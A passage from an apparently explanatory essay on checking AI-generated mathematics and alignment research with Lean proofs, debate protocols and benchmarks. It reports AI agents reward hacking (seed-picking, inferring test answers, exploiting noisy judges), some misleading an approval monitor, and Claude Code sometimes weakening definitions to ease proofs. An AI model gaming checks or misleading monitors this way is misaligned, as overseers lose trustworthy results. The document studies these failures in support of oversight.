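Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a separate log of his checks. He found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that his run of the official kernel on the full export had not finished on 22 November, though other kernels had accepted it. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved that day. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

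Comparator can't detect an error in the human-written statement. A proof of the faulty twin prime statement above would pass. OpenAI's code for Lech's conjecture is in a folder of Comparator challenges, but the theorem it concerns is not the headline result.

So people need a way to test the statement itself. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* describes how Sutherland checked whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A definition that had accidentally become too weak would probably fail this test. For the faulty twin prime statement, the test would be to derive from it that p + 2 is also prime for infinitely many primes p, and nobody could do that.

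AI can also help find mismatches. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare the Navier–Stokes lemma with its Lean version, and it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. But they had told it which lemma worried them, so this is weak evidence that it would have found the problem unprompted.

Sometimes the fact that a theorem was proved is evidence that it was stated correctly. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He thinks by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be incomplete and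 the theorem false. This reasoning works when errors tend to make a theorem false, but the twin prime example shows that some errors make a theorem easier to prove.

None of these tests measures faithfulness in general. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm could, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve in every case. Their result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out people agreeing on a particular statement, especially a short one in familiar terms.

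### Why mathematics is the model case

The Riemann check took a day largely because people had already done the hardest human work. Mathematicians had agreed for generations on what the hypothesis means, and Mathlib's reviewers had vetted the formal version before Alpöge had a proof. Buzzard's team is preparing in the same way for other theorems. Xena's *Formalising modern research mathematics in real time* mentions 50 Lean statements his researchers wrote, each for an important recent theorem from the *Annals*.

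The statement was also much shorter than the proof, which helped. In Mathlib the Riemann hypothesis takes one line, so a number theorist can examine it closely and leave the other 17 million lines to the kernel. If AI produced large numbers of papers, reviewers would have much less work because they would need to read only the statements and definitions. They save less when the library lacks settled definitions for a field. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Clay problem, depends on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, which a reviewer would have to read to know what a proof had established.

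Finally, the check is fast and covers every step. One independent kernel accepted the Riemann proof in 28 minutes and another in about three, while the Kepler referees took four years and remained unsure. Better writing won't help a proof pass, so an AI trained to get proofs accepted has little to gain from making a bad argument persuasive. It could still gain by proving a theorem that is easier than it looks, so reviewers should spend their time on the theorem's statement and write it themselves before the AI starts work.

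## Which alignment problems can be stated as formal targets?

Alignment researchers have far fewer agreed statements to prove than mathematicians do. One such statement, the quantilizer theorem, has a proof only a few lines long, so it is easy to see how much of a safety claim a machine could check.

### The quantilizer theorem

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. It is an alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger of such an agent with the example of one that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

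A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human trader, would take each possible action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from that fraction. With q = 0.01, it acts as the trader would on the best-scoring 1% of occasions.

Now give every action a cost that is never negative. The theorem is that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base. To see why, write P(a) for the base probability of an action and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. Keeping a fraction q of the probability and rescaling it to add up to 1 multiplies a probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action. Multiply both sides by the cost c(a) and add up over all actions:

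Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a)

Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the trader's actions cause a crash with probability 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes a crash with probability at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. It reaches that limit if all the crash-causing actions are among the top 1% by score. With q = 0.001, the bound is 1, so it gives no protection. The bound applies to a single choice, so even with q = 0.01, the expected number of crashes after ten choices could be as high as 1.

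In Lean, the target could look like this:

```
theorem quantilizer_bound {A : Type} [Fintype A]
    (base quant cost : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ) (hq : 0 < q)
    (hcost : ∀ a, 0 ≤ cost a)
    (hquant : ∀ a, quant a ≤ base a / q) :
    ∑ a, quant a * cost a ≤ (∑ a, base a * cost a) / q := by
  sorry
```

An AI could replace "sorry" with a proof, and no reviewer would need to read it. But Lean would have checked only the arithmetic. It can't check whether the base is safe. To estimate a probability of 0.001, someone would have to watch the trader make thousands of decisions, and a kind of disaster that has never happened wouldn't show up. Lean also can't check whether the cost captures the harm people care about. If the cost includes crashes but not fraud, the theorem gives no bound on fraud.

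The bound can fail if costs can be negative. Suppose half the trader's actions do harm, with a cost of 1, and half do good, with a cost of −1. The base's expected cost is 0, so the formula would give a bound of 0. But if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only harmful actions and has an expected cost of 1. The theorem therefore applies only if people count harms without letting benefits cancel them, which is hard to justify for a general-purpose agent that could do much of both.

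Finally, somebody would have to build the agent. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

### Writing the statement by hand

A mathematician with experience in Lean has proposed building a public collection of targets like this one. It could include quantilizers, other early MIRI work, and research by the theorists John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. For each result, a human would write a short article in ordinary mathematical language with only the definitions and the statement to prove, and note any differences from the source.

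The human would then write a Lean target file that follows the article closely. AI systems would do most of the proving in a separate solution file, and Comparator would confirm that the two files match.

The target file would also contain sanity-check lemmas, which are small results that should hold if the definitions are right. The quantilizer code above needs at least one, because it assumes the inequality in `hquant` without defining the top fraction of actions. A lemma should prove that an agent built by the top-fraction rule satisfies that inequality. Another useful check is an example that meets all the assumptions at once, because Lean can prove anything from contradictory assumptions.

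The proposal calls for humans to write the statements because AI systems are already good at proofs but less trustworthy with definitions. Its author had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The author also suggested testing how well people can spot deliberately misleading formalisations, which would be worth doing before anyone relied on this procedure.

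The same proposal concedes that theoretical AI safety needs good definitions and conjectures more than it needs proofs. The field doesn't yet have a good mathematical definition of what makes an AI system safe. The proposal still describes practising on existing statements as worthwhile, so that people would have the skills and tools ready when more capable AI arrived.

When an AI writes the statements as well, a theorem may prove less than it appears to, as a dispute on an online forum in 2026 showed. An independent researcher had used AI to map alignment's open problems and express parts of the map in Lean. The project included theorems about debate, a method in which two AIs argue and a human judges. One reader of the code concluded that a theorem with "debate" in its name was a trivial inequality between integers. Another theorem seemed to show that a single error by the judge can certify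 a false claim, but it covered only one example, in which both the judge and the verdict were wrong.

It is easy to write a theorem of this kind. Here is an invented one:

```
theorem honest_debate_is_safe (truth judge : ℕ)
    (h : judge < truth) : judge ≤ truth :=
  Nat.le_of_lt h
```

Lean accepts the proof because a number that is less than another is also less than or equal to it. The words "honest", "debate" and "safe" do not affect the proof.

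The researcher agreed that one name was misleading and that the judge-error result should not have been presented as a general theorem. He defended other parts of the project, including a small debate game derived without adding axioms. He explained that many of the axioms the reader distrusted were hypotheses for others to examine. That is a legitimate use of an axiom. But the problem came to light because someone read the statements, and a reader who saw only that the project compiled could easily have mistaken the hypotheses for results.

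### A conjecture about explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mainly on theory, wants to explain the behaviour of neural networks well enough to predict failures that no test has found. This plan works only if such explanations exist, and ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* tries to state that assumption mathematically. It builds on mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

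ARC's conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn one string of bits into another so that no two inputs give the same output. In a circuit that works on 30-bit strings, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them would be expected to do so. The chance that none did would be around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

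Some circuits nevertheless have this property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, so an input and its output can't both end in ten zeros. This coincidence has an obvious explanation. ARC conjectures that every such coincidence has an explanation that a computer can check quickly.

More precisely, the conjecture is that there is a fast algorithm, called a verifier, that reads a circuit and a hint and then accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short hint must make the verifier accept. It must also reject 99% of random circuits, whatever the hint. Solving the problem would require finding such a verifier.

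ARC needed several attempts to reach this statement. In an early version, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. A verifier could pass by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if it always got 1, which doesn't explain why the circuit behaves that way. ARC acknowledges that the current version might have a similar loophole and says it would revise the conjecture if it does. If an AI found such a loophole, it would have a valid proof of the conjecture as written, and humans would have to decide that the proof didn't count.

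If there is no loophole, the conjecture may be impossible to prove. ARC suspects that, if true, it is independent of the standard axioms of set theory, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. Disproving it would also be very hard. The conjecture is a much weaker form of the claim that NP = coNP, roughly that if every "yes" answer to a type of question has a short proof, so does every "no" answer. Most computer scientists doubt that claim, but whether it is true is one of the field's central open problems, and disproving the conjecture would settle it.

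As of late 2026, the conjecture appears to be open. The 2025 follow-up *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. ARC thinks people could realistically find a verifier that probably works, even if nobody can ever prove that it does. Reviewers would then have to judge the verifier by testing and argument, even though the target is precise and formal.

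Most of ARC's recent progress has been on a more practical problem. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC turned in 2025 to estimating a network's average output more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. ARC wants to do this "mechanistically", which roughly means without ever assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

One researcher at ARC illustrates the idea by asking whether more of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even or an odd number of prime factors. If you check 1,000 of them and find 520 with an even count and 480 with an odd count, sampling would suggest that even counts lead by 4% overall. A mechanistic estimate includes the observed lead of 40 and assumes that the rest balance out, which gives a lead of about 0.000004%. The difference matters for a model that behaves well during tests, because it could behave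 very differently elsewhere.

ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, when their weights are random. It has launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on its methods. The problem is a good formal target because anyone can measure an algorithm's accuracy and running time.

A trained network is a much harder case than a random one because training adds structure. The same researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of such structure, and that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. ARC would also like to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated this goal as a well-defined conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organization about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI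 makes its work obsolete.

### Guarantees for debate

Research on debate has produced theorems. In the original form of debate, one AI, Alice, defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. Another AI, Bob, disputes one of them, and Alice breaks that claim into smaller ones. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge.

Alice can hide a false claim where Bob can't find it. Suppose she says that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both AIs can run a fast test that shows she is wrong. She then divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, but to find them, Bob would have to factor the number, which neither AI can do. He has to guess, and he usually picks a true claim and loses. Researchers call this the obfuscated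 arguments problem, and it has also arisen in experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's claims instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then pick a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither AI knows which of 100 claims is false, Bob can give each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only one percentage point and she earns almost nothing.

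Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob in this protocol if she knows the answers to her smaller claims and her argument is stable. They also prove that for every dishonest Alice, even one with an unstable argument, there is a Bob who beats her on average without using vastly more computation than she does.

An argument is stable if small errors in its parts can't easily overturn the conclusion. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer it relies on has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support some assumption, and that 66 of them do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong for her to lose the majority, which makes ρ about 4. If she claims that only 50 do, one error is enough, and ρ is 50.

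The result still needs work before anyone could use it. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims in each step. With ten claims, that is about a billion. The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the six researchers found and fixed the error. A proof assistant such as Lean would probably have exposed it, since the proof wouldn't have gone through, but the researchers would still have had to work out the new definition themselves.

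*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on the protocol in October. Bob can now either object that Alice's argument is too fragile or choose one of her claims to pursue. If Alice falsely says that 66 of the 99 papers support her, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of hitting a false claim. If the same is true at each of three levels, he reaches a false claim at the bottom about once in 64 debates. Running 300 debates would catch Alice with 99% probability, while an exhaustive check would cover about 970,000 claims.

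This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each AI whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them. To extend debate to more problems, researchers will have to model human judgement in more detail.

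Both theorems assume that the human judges the final claim correctly. On a hard-to-supervise task the human may be wrong, so a debate that follows the protocol could still end in the wrong answer. People must also agree on a rule for combining the smaller claims. "Believe what most correct papers support" may be good enough for a statistical assumption, but nobody has such a rule for deciding whether a new model is scheming.

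Stability could be a problem for alignment too. Many safety arguments fail if a single assumption is wrong, such as the assumption that results from weaker models carry over to a stronger one. The protocols are designed to reject all such arguments, including correct ones, because they can't tell which are correct. That is the right way to err when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it could leave some of the most important alignment claims undecided.

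### Proving that an AI's output is safe

Formal methods could also check an AI's output without anyone having to understand the AI. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification.

*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, a 2026 essay, groups this with related ideas and focuses on code. If people can specify what safe code must do, an AI can write the code and prove that the code meets the specification, and the proof is just as valid if the AI is misaligned.

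The essay itself lists several objections. Code could meet its specification and still be dangerous in a way the specification doesn't cover. A capable AI could hack the verifier. It could also achieve its goals by influencing the humans who read its output, and research findings are an obvious way to do that. And many tasks don't involve code at all.

Trading software shows how a specification can fall short. A developer might require a proof that the software never places an order above a certain size. The software could comply and still crash the market with thousands of small orders. The developer could then limit the total, but would still have to think of every other way the software could cause a crash. The essay calls specification the root issue, and says that nobody has "even remotely" solved it and that the programme is unlikely to work until someone does.

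One commenter thought even this was too optimistic. The commenter argued that better tools for writing specifications would help people say what they mean, but a proof could never show that the specification captures the world. The essay's author agreed. Another commenter worried that the research would make misaligned agents better at programming, and the author shared that concern.

The approach has a more modest use in automated alignment research, where much of the work is writing code for experiments. A human could require proof that an experiment's code never trains a model on examples from the held-out test. An agent then couldn't break this rule, by accident or on purpose, if the specification covered every way test examples could get into the training data. Paraphrased test questions are harder to rule out than exact copies. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the test measures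 anything important.

### Theory as a filter

The largest investment in formal work so far is Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented AI debate, leads it. Resolution has a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depends on its hiring and computing needs.

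Resolution expects AI agents to generate far more research directions than people can follow up. Experiments can eliminate some of them, and Resolution argues that theory provides a second filter. In its words, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds. It offers no measurements to support these numbers, but the lower bound from Li and colleagues is a good example of how theory can filter research directions. An agent that knows about the bound needn't look for a much better black-box protocol.

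Resolution expects its proofs to concern "toy" settings, so experiments could still add confidence even after a formal proof. It hopes to prove that certain training methods make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare if training runs for long enough on enough data. Learning theorists have such guarantees for some simpler algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution isn't trying to prove them for neural networks. Instead, it would make assumptions about training and then try to make real training fit them as closely as possible.

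A theorem also gives researchers a list of assumptions to test. For debate, they could measure how often human judges are wrong about the final claims, how stable real arguments are, and whether training produces the strategies in the theorem. Resolution notes that debate would be useless if the safe strategies existed but practical training never reached them. A standard for accepting a debate method could therefore require a proof and an experiment to test each assumption.

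Someone still has to choose which theorems are worth proving. Resolution says current models have less of the judgement this takes than the best human researchers, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It also says automation may not work in time, even if the AIs aren't scheming.

### How much of the field this covers

Nobody has counted how many alignment problems have formal targets, but the share is probably small. *Returning to ARC* places the large majority of current alignment research in three areas: shaping how models generalise from training, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. Most of that work is experiments on trained models and rarely ends in a theorem. One commenter objected that more effort goes into building training environments that reward good behaviour, which is even further from a formal target.

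A reasonable guess is that a proof could settle the main claim in less than a tenth of today's alignment research. Formal checks could cover part of many more projects, particularly their code and mathematics. The share that proofs can settle could grow quickly if researchers found better definitions, because proofs now take little work to produce. But a theorem about debate or quantilizers would still depend on facts about people and trained models that researchers have to measure.

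## What happens when AI researchers are scored on a benchmark?

The simplest standard for judging claims about trained models is to score every method on a benchmark and accept the ones that do well. Anthropic has tried this twice with AI agents as the researchers. In the first experiment, the agents scored remarkably well but cheated in several ways. The second experiment had better defences against cheating, so its results are easier to trust.

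### The weak-to-strong experiment

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels, the main task was to read two chatbot answers and pick the one people preferred. The other two tasks were to judge whether a solution to a maths or coding problem was correct.

The score was performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak teacher and the ceiling that a method recovers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at about $22 an hour. If the weak teacher's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

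At face value, the agents' score of 0.97 means they had almost solved the problem for this dataset, but some of it may come from methods that happened to suit the test questions. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and the server scored them on those questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had essentially become a validation set, which is data researchers use to choose between methods.

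When the researchers moved two of the agents' methods to maths and code, the best one worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there.

Wen and colleagues also tested one method, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they didn't get good enough judgements from the model because they made it choose between two answers without reasoning first. That may be right, but they haven't tested it. For now, a high PGR on small models is weak evidence that a method will help a large one.

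### Cheating that nobody predicted

Wen and colleagues found four kinds of reward hacking:

- Agents found accidental patterns in the data that gave away the labels.
- They tried many random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, and kept the luckiest result.
- They used the server's scores to work out the answers to some test questions.
- On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked.

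Running a program is normally a good way to check it, but here it was cheating because the task stood in for problems that humans have no similar way to check.

None of the researchers had predicted any of these hacks, although they had worked hard to make the data difficult to exploit. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level, so that a program's difficulty did not predict whether it was correct. When they patched the environment, the agents found new hacks, which may limit how much a standard can settle in advance. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten for hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated anyway.

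Test questions from a different source didn't reliably expose the cheating either. On maths and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on those questions, presumably because the questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

### A benchmark with more defences

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the more practical task of training known alignment failures out of a small open model. They chose ten failures, including deception, hallucination, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure.

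An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. It then received a score and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed 1,601 methods.

The new design blocked several of the old hacks. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and a separate program tested it on questions the agents never saw. Before training began, a monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the agent's write-up, which the agent had to freeze before seeing any results.

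Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score.

### Why the score is a geometric mean

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The jailbreak benchmarks, for instance, disguised harmful requests in three different ways. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

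share closed = (trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean. For three benchmarks, that means multiplying the shares together and taking the cube root. Here are three invented methods:

| Method | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 10% | 57% | 40% |
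| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Method C has the highest ordinary average and method B the lowest, but B has the highest geometric mean and C scores zero. Under the geometric mean, an agent therefore can't succeed by perfecting the easy benchmarks and ignoring the hard one. In the sycophancy run, the winning method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was only 26% because it did badly on the third.

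Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents optimise for only one benchmark. The benchmark covered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model is processing. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second and −12% on a third, where the trained model did worse than the original.

They repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but its winning method made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks the team hadn't seen.

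### What the gates caught and what they missed

A model that refuses every request is impossible to jailbreak but useless. A safety benchmark therefore needs a gate, a separate test that a method must pass regardless of its benchmark score.

In a week-long run on a larger model, GLM-4-32B, agents worked on ten failures at once. One gate rejected models that had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best method to pass every gate scored 21.6. The highest-scoring method got 48.0, but it failed the refusal gate, as did every method that scored between the two. Without that gate, the agents would have delivered a model that scored more than twice as high but refused more harmless requests.

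The gate for general ability was much weaker. It used 300 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, 200 school maths problems and 200 instruction-following tasks. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these three sets was entirely below the original model's.

Suppose the original model gets 80% of 200 questions right, with an interval of about 74% to 86%. If the trained model gets 70%, its interval is about 64% to 76%. The two intervals overlap, so the method passes, although the model may well have lost ten points.

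According to an appendix, the gate would miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered its model's maths score by ten points. No single drop was large enough to fail the gate, but a fall in instruction-following in all ten runs is hard to attribute to chance, even though some runs started from the same model. Chen and colleagues accept that the gate "rules out a collapse" but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

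A better capability check would require evidence that the loss is small. To show that a model scoring 80% had lost less than three points, researchers would need around 1,400 questions for each model, or fewer if they compared the two models' answers question by question. An acceptance standard should therefore state the largest loss that may go undetected, because without that figure, readers can't tell how much capability a model that passed might have lost.

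### How much the agents cheated the second time

After each run, another monitor read the agents' logs, including their written reasoning. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the monitor that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category.

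No flagged method became a winning method, and only one, a rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its failure.

This is a large improvement on the first experiment, but 2.4% is a minimum because the monitors could count only the cheating they recognised. Both the agents and the monitors were Claude models, so they may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Agents that tried harder might evade the same monitors more often.

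### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had published on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Anthropic's researchers implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

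However, the agents saw every result and could adjust, while the humans never saw a score. If a human's idea made the model worse at maths, its author couldn't find out and fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability gate and scored above zero.

The agents' figure was also the highest score among about 150 methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how well that method performs. Suppose all 150 methods have a true score of 40, and chance typically moves each result by about 5 points. The highest result would average about 53, even though no method is better than any other.

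Luck can't explain all of the agents' lead over human ideas. Chen and colleagues report that, for jailbreaks, the agents' best method closed 67% of the gap, while the best human idea closed 10%. But the agents took 14.5 hours to overtake that idea, so their early attempts were no better than it. Much of their lead probably came from being able to make repeated attempts.

Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine what the agents find. Cost favours this arrangement, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. In a separate test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't, so the agents didn't seem to need help with the search. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison of agents and human researchers. A fairer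 test of skill would give the humans the same scores and the same number of attempts.

### The hidden benchmark and the final audit

For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, which had to test the same underlying problem in a different setting. For prompt injection, the agents optimised on text-based attacks, and the hidden benchmark tested a model using software tools. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was only new games from a benchmark the agents had already seen, which is an easier test to pass. The top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

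One hidden benchmark can still give the wrong impression. The method that agents developed on a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 69% of the gap on the hidden benchmark but failed on two others. If the researchers had relied on the hidden benchmark alone, they would have concluded that the method worked generally.

They also used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further. A score used to pick a winner is probably a little too high, for the same reason as the best of 150, so they needed a final test that they had not used to make any choices.

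The study used Petri, an automated audit in which an AI auditor invents a new situation and tries to make the model misbehave in a conversation of up to five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Models using the chosen methods were rated safer than the original models for almost every type of failure and conversation length. This is the study's strongest evidence that the agents had improved behaviour and not just scores. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so any blind spot it had would affect both roles.

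For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard:

| Model | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard did much better on the audit than those at the bottom, but the winners did only about as well as those in the middle. The benchmarks may have been too limited to guide further improvement, or these small models may already have been about as safe as 30 minutes of training could make them. Audit scores may also have still been improving, but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. In any case, a standard that accepts only the top scorer would rely on differences that may not matter.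 A better standard would set a threshold, then use a new test to compare every method that passes.

The final audit is useful only as long as nobody optimises for it. In an early trial on a more realistic model, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But this time the agent was trying to raise its score on the audit itself, Petri, so confirming the 65% would take a different final test.

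### Score-chasing in other experiments

Another group of alignment researchers reported similar behaviour from Claude agents that competed on a shared leaderboard. The researchers asked one team of agents to collect evidence for a contentious claim about the AI safety community and present it in a blog post, which a language model judge scored. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had discovered that the judge's scores were noisy, and they kept resubmitting the same post until one copy got a lucky score.

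The researchers intervened to ask for better science, but the agents continued to put the score first. A second run with a different model had a similar result. The researchers admit that they may have encouraged this by deciding the post's conclusion in advance, which could have suggested to the agents that honesty mattered less than usual.

The most successful run had a broken benchmark. The agents had to install a backdoor that would survive further training, and they reached the maximum score almost immediately. Unable to score any higher, they invented harder tests and used them to develop a better method. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the run. This suggests that the agents who chased scores in other runs could have done more useful research, though a single task doesn't show that agents work better without a score.

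Telling an agent about the hidden test may not be enough to stop it from optimizing for the visible score. One programmer told Claude that its true goal was to do well on images it would never see, and that the visible score was only a proxy. Claude's last 13 submissions were still the same algorithm with different random seeds.

### What a high score leaves open

Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a method works. That is true of each decision, and it protects against a persuasive but wrong paper. But humans chose the benchmarks, after reading about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate to check that its answers were right and that it tested the intended behaviour. If they misjudged a benchmark, every method for the failure it was meant to measure would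 be scored against a flawed test.

Every score in both experiments is a proxy. Chen and colleagues deliberately tested only whether models lie under pressure, which is a different problem from lying because someone told them to. A high score on their deception benchmarks is therefore little evidence about whether a model will lie when told to, and even less about whether it is scheming. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer might well do before releasing a model.

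A benchmark can support a narrow claim, such as that a method reduced a particular behaviour in a model of a certain size without a large loss of ability. A reviewer could accept that claim without trusting the agent that made it. The reviewer would need a separate argument that the result carries over before accepting that the method would make a frontier model honest, and the production trial by Wen and colleagues is a reason not to assume it does.

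Some failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet or they are too rare to measure. The audits of the larger models used 548 conversations for each method. If a model did something dangerous in one out of every 10,000 conversations, an audit of that size would miss it about 95% of the time. In a million conversations a day, the same model would do it about 100 times.

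## Can judges be tested on research with planted flaws?

When no benchmark can settle a claim, a person or an AI has to judge the research, and normally nobody knows how many errors that judge misses. One way to find out is for researchers to plant errors in a paper, record them, and give the paper to a judge who doesn't know where they are. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that the judge finds.

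The judge should also review papers with nothing planted in them. A judge who objected to every sentence would find every flaw, so a detection rate means little without a count of the judge's objections to things that aren't wrong.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Software testers use planted errors to estimate how many genuine ones are left in a program. They call this fault seeding, and it can be applied to a research paper too. Suppose an editor plants 20 errors, and a reviewer finds 15 of them plus 6 natural errors that were already in the paper. The detection rate is 15/20, or 75%. If the reviewer also found 75% of the natural errors, then

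natural errors = 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8

and two of them are still in the paper.

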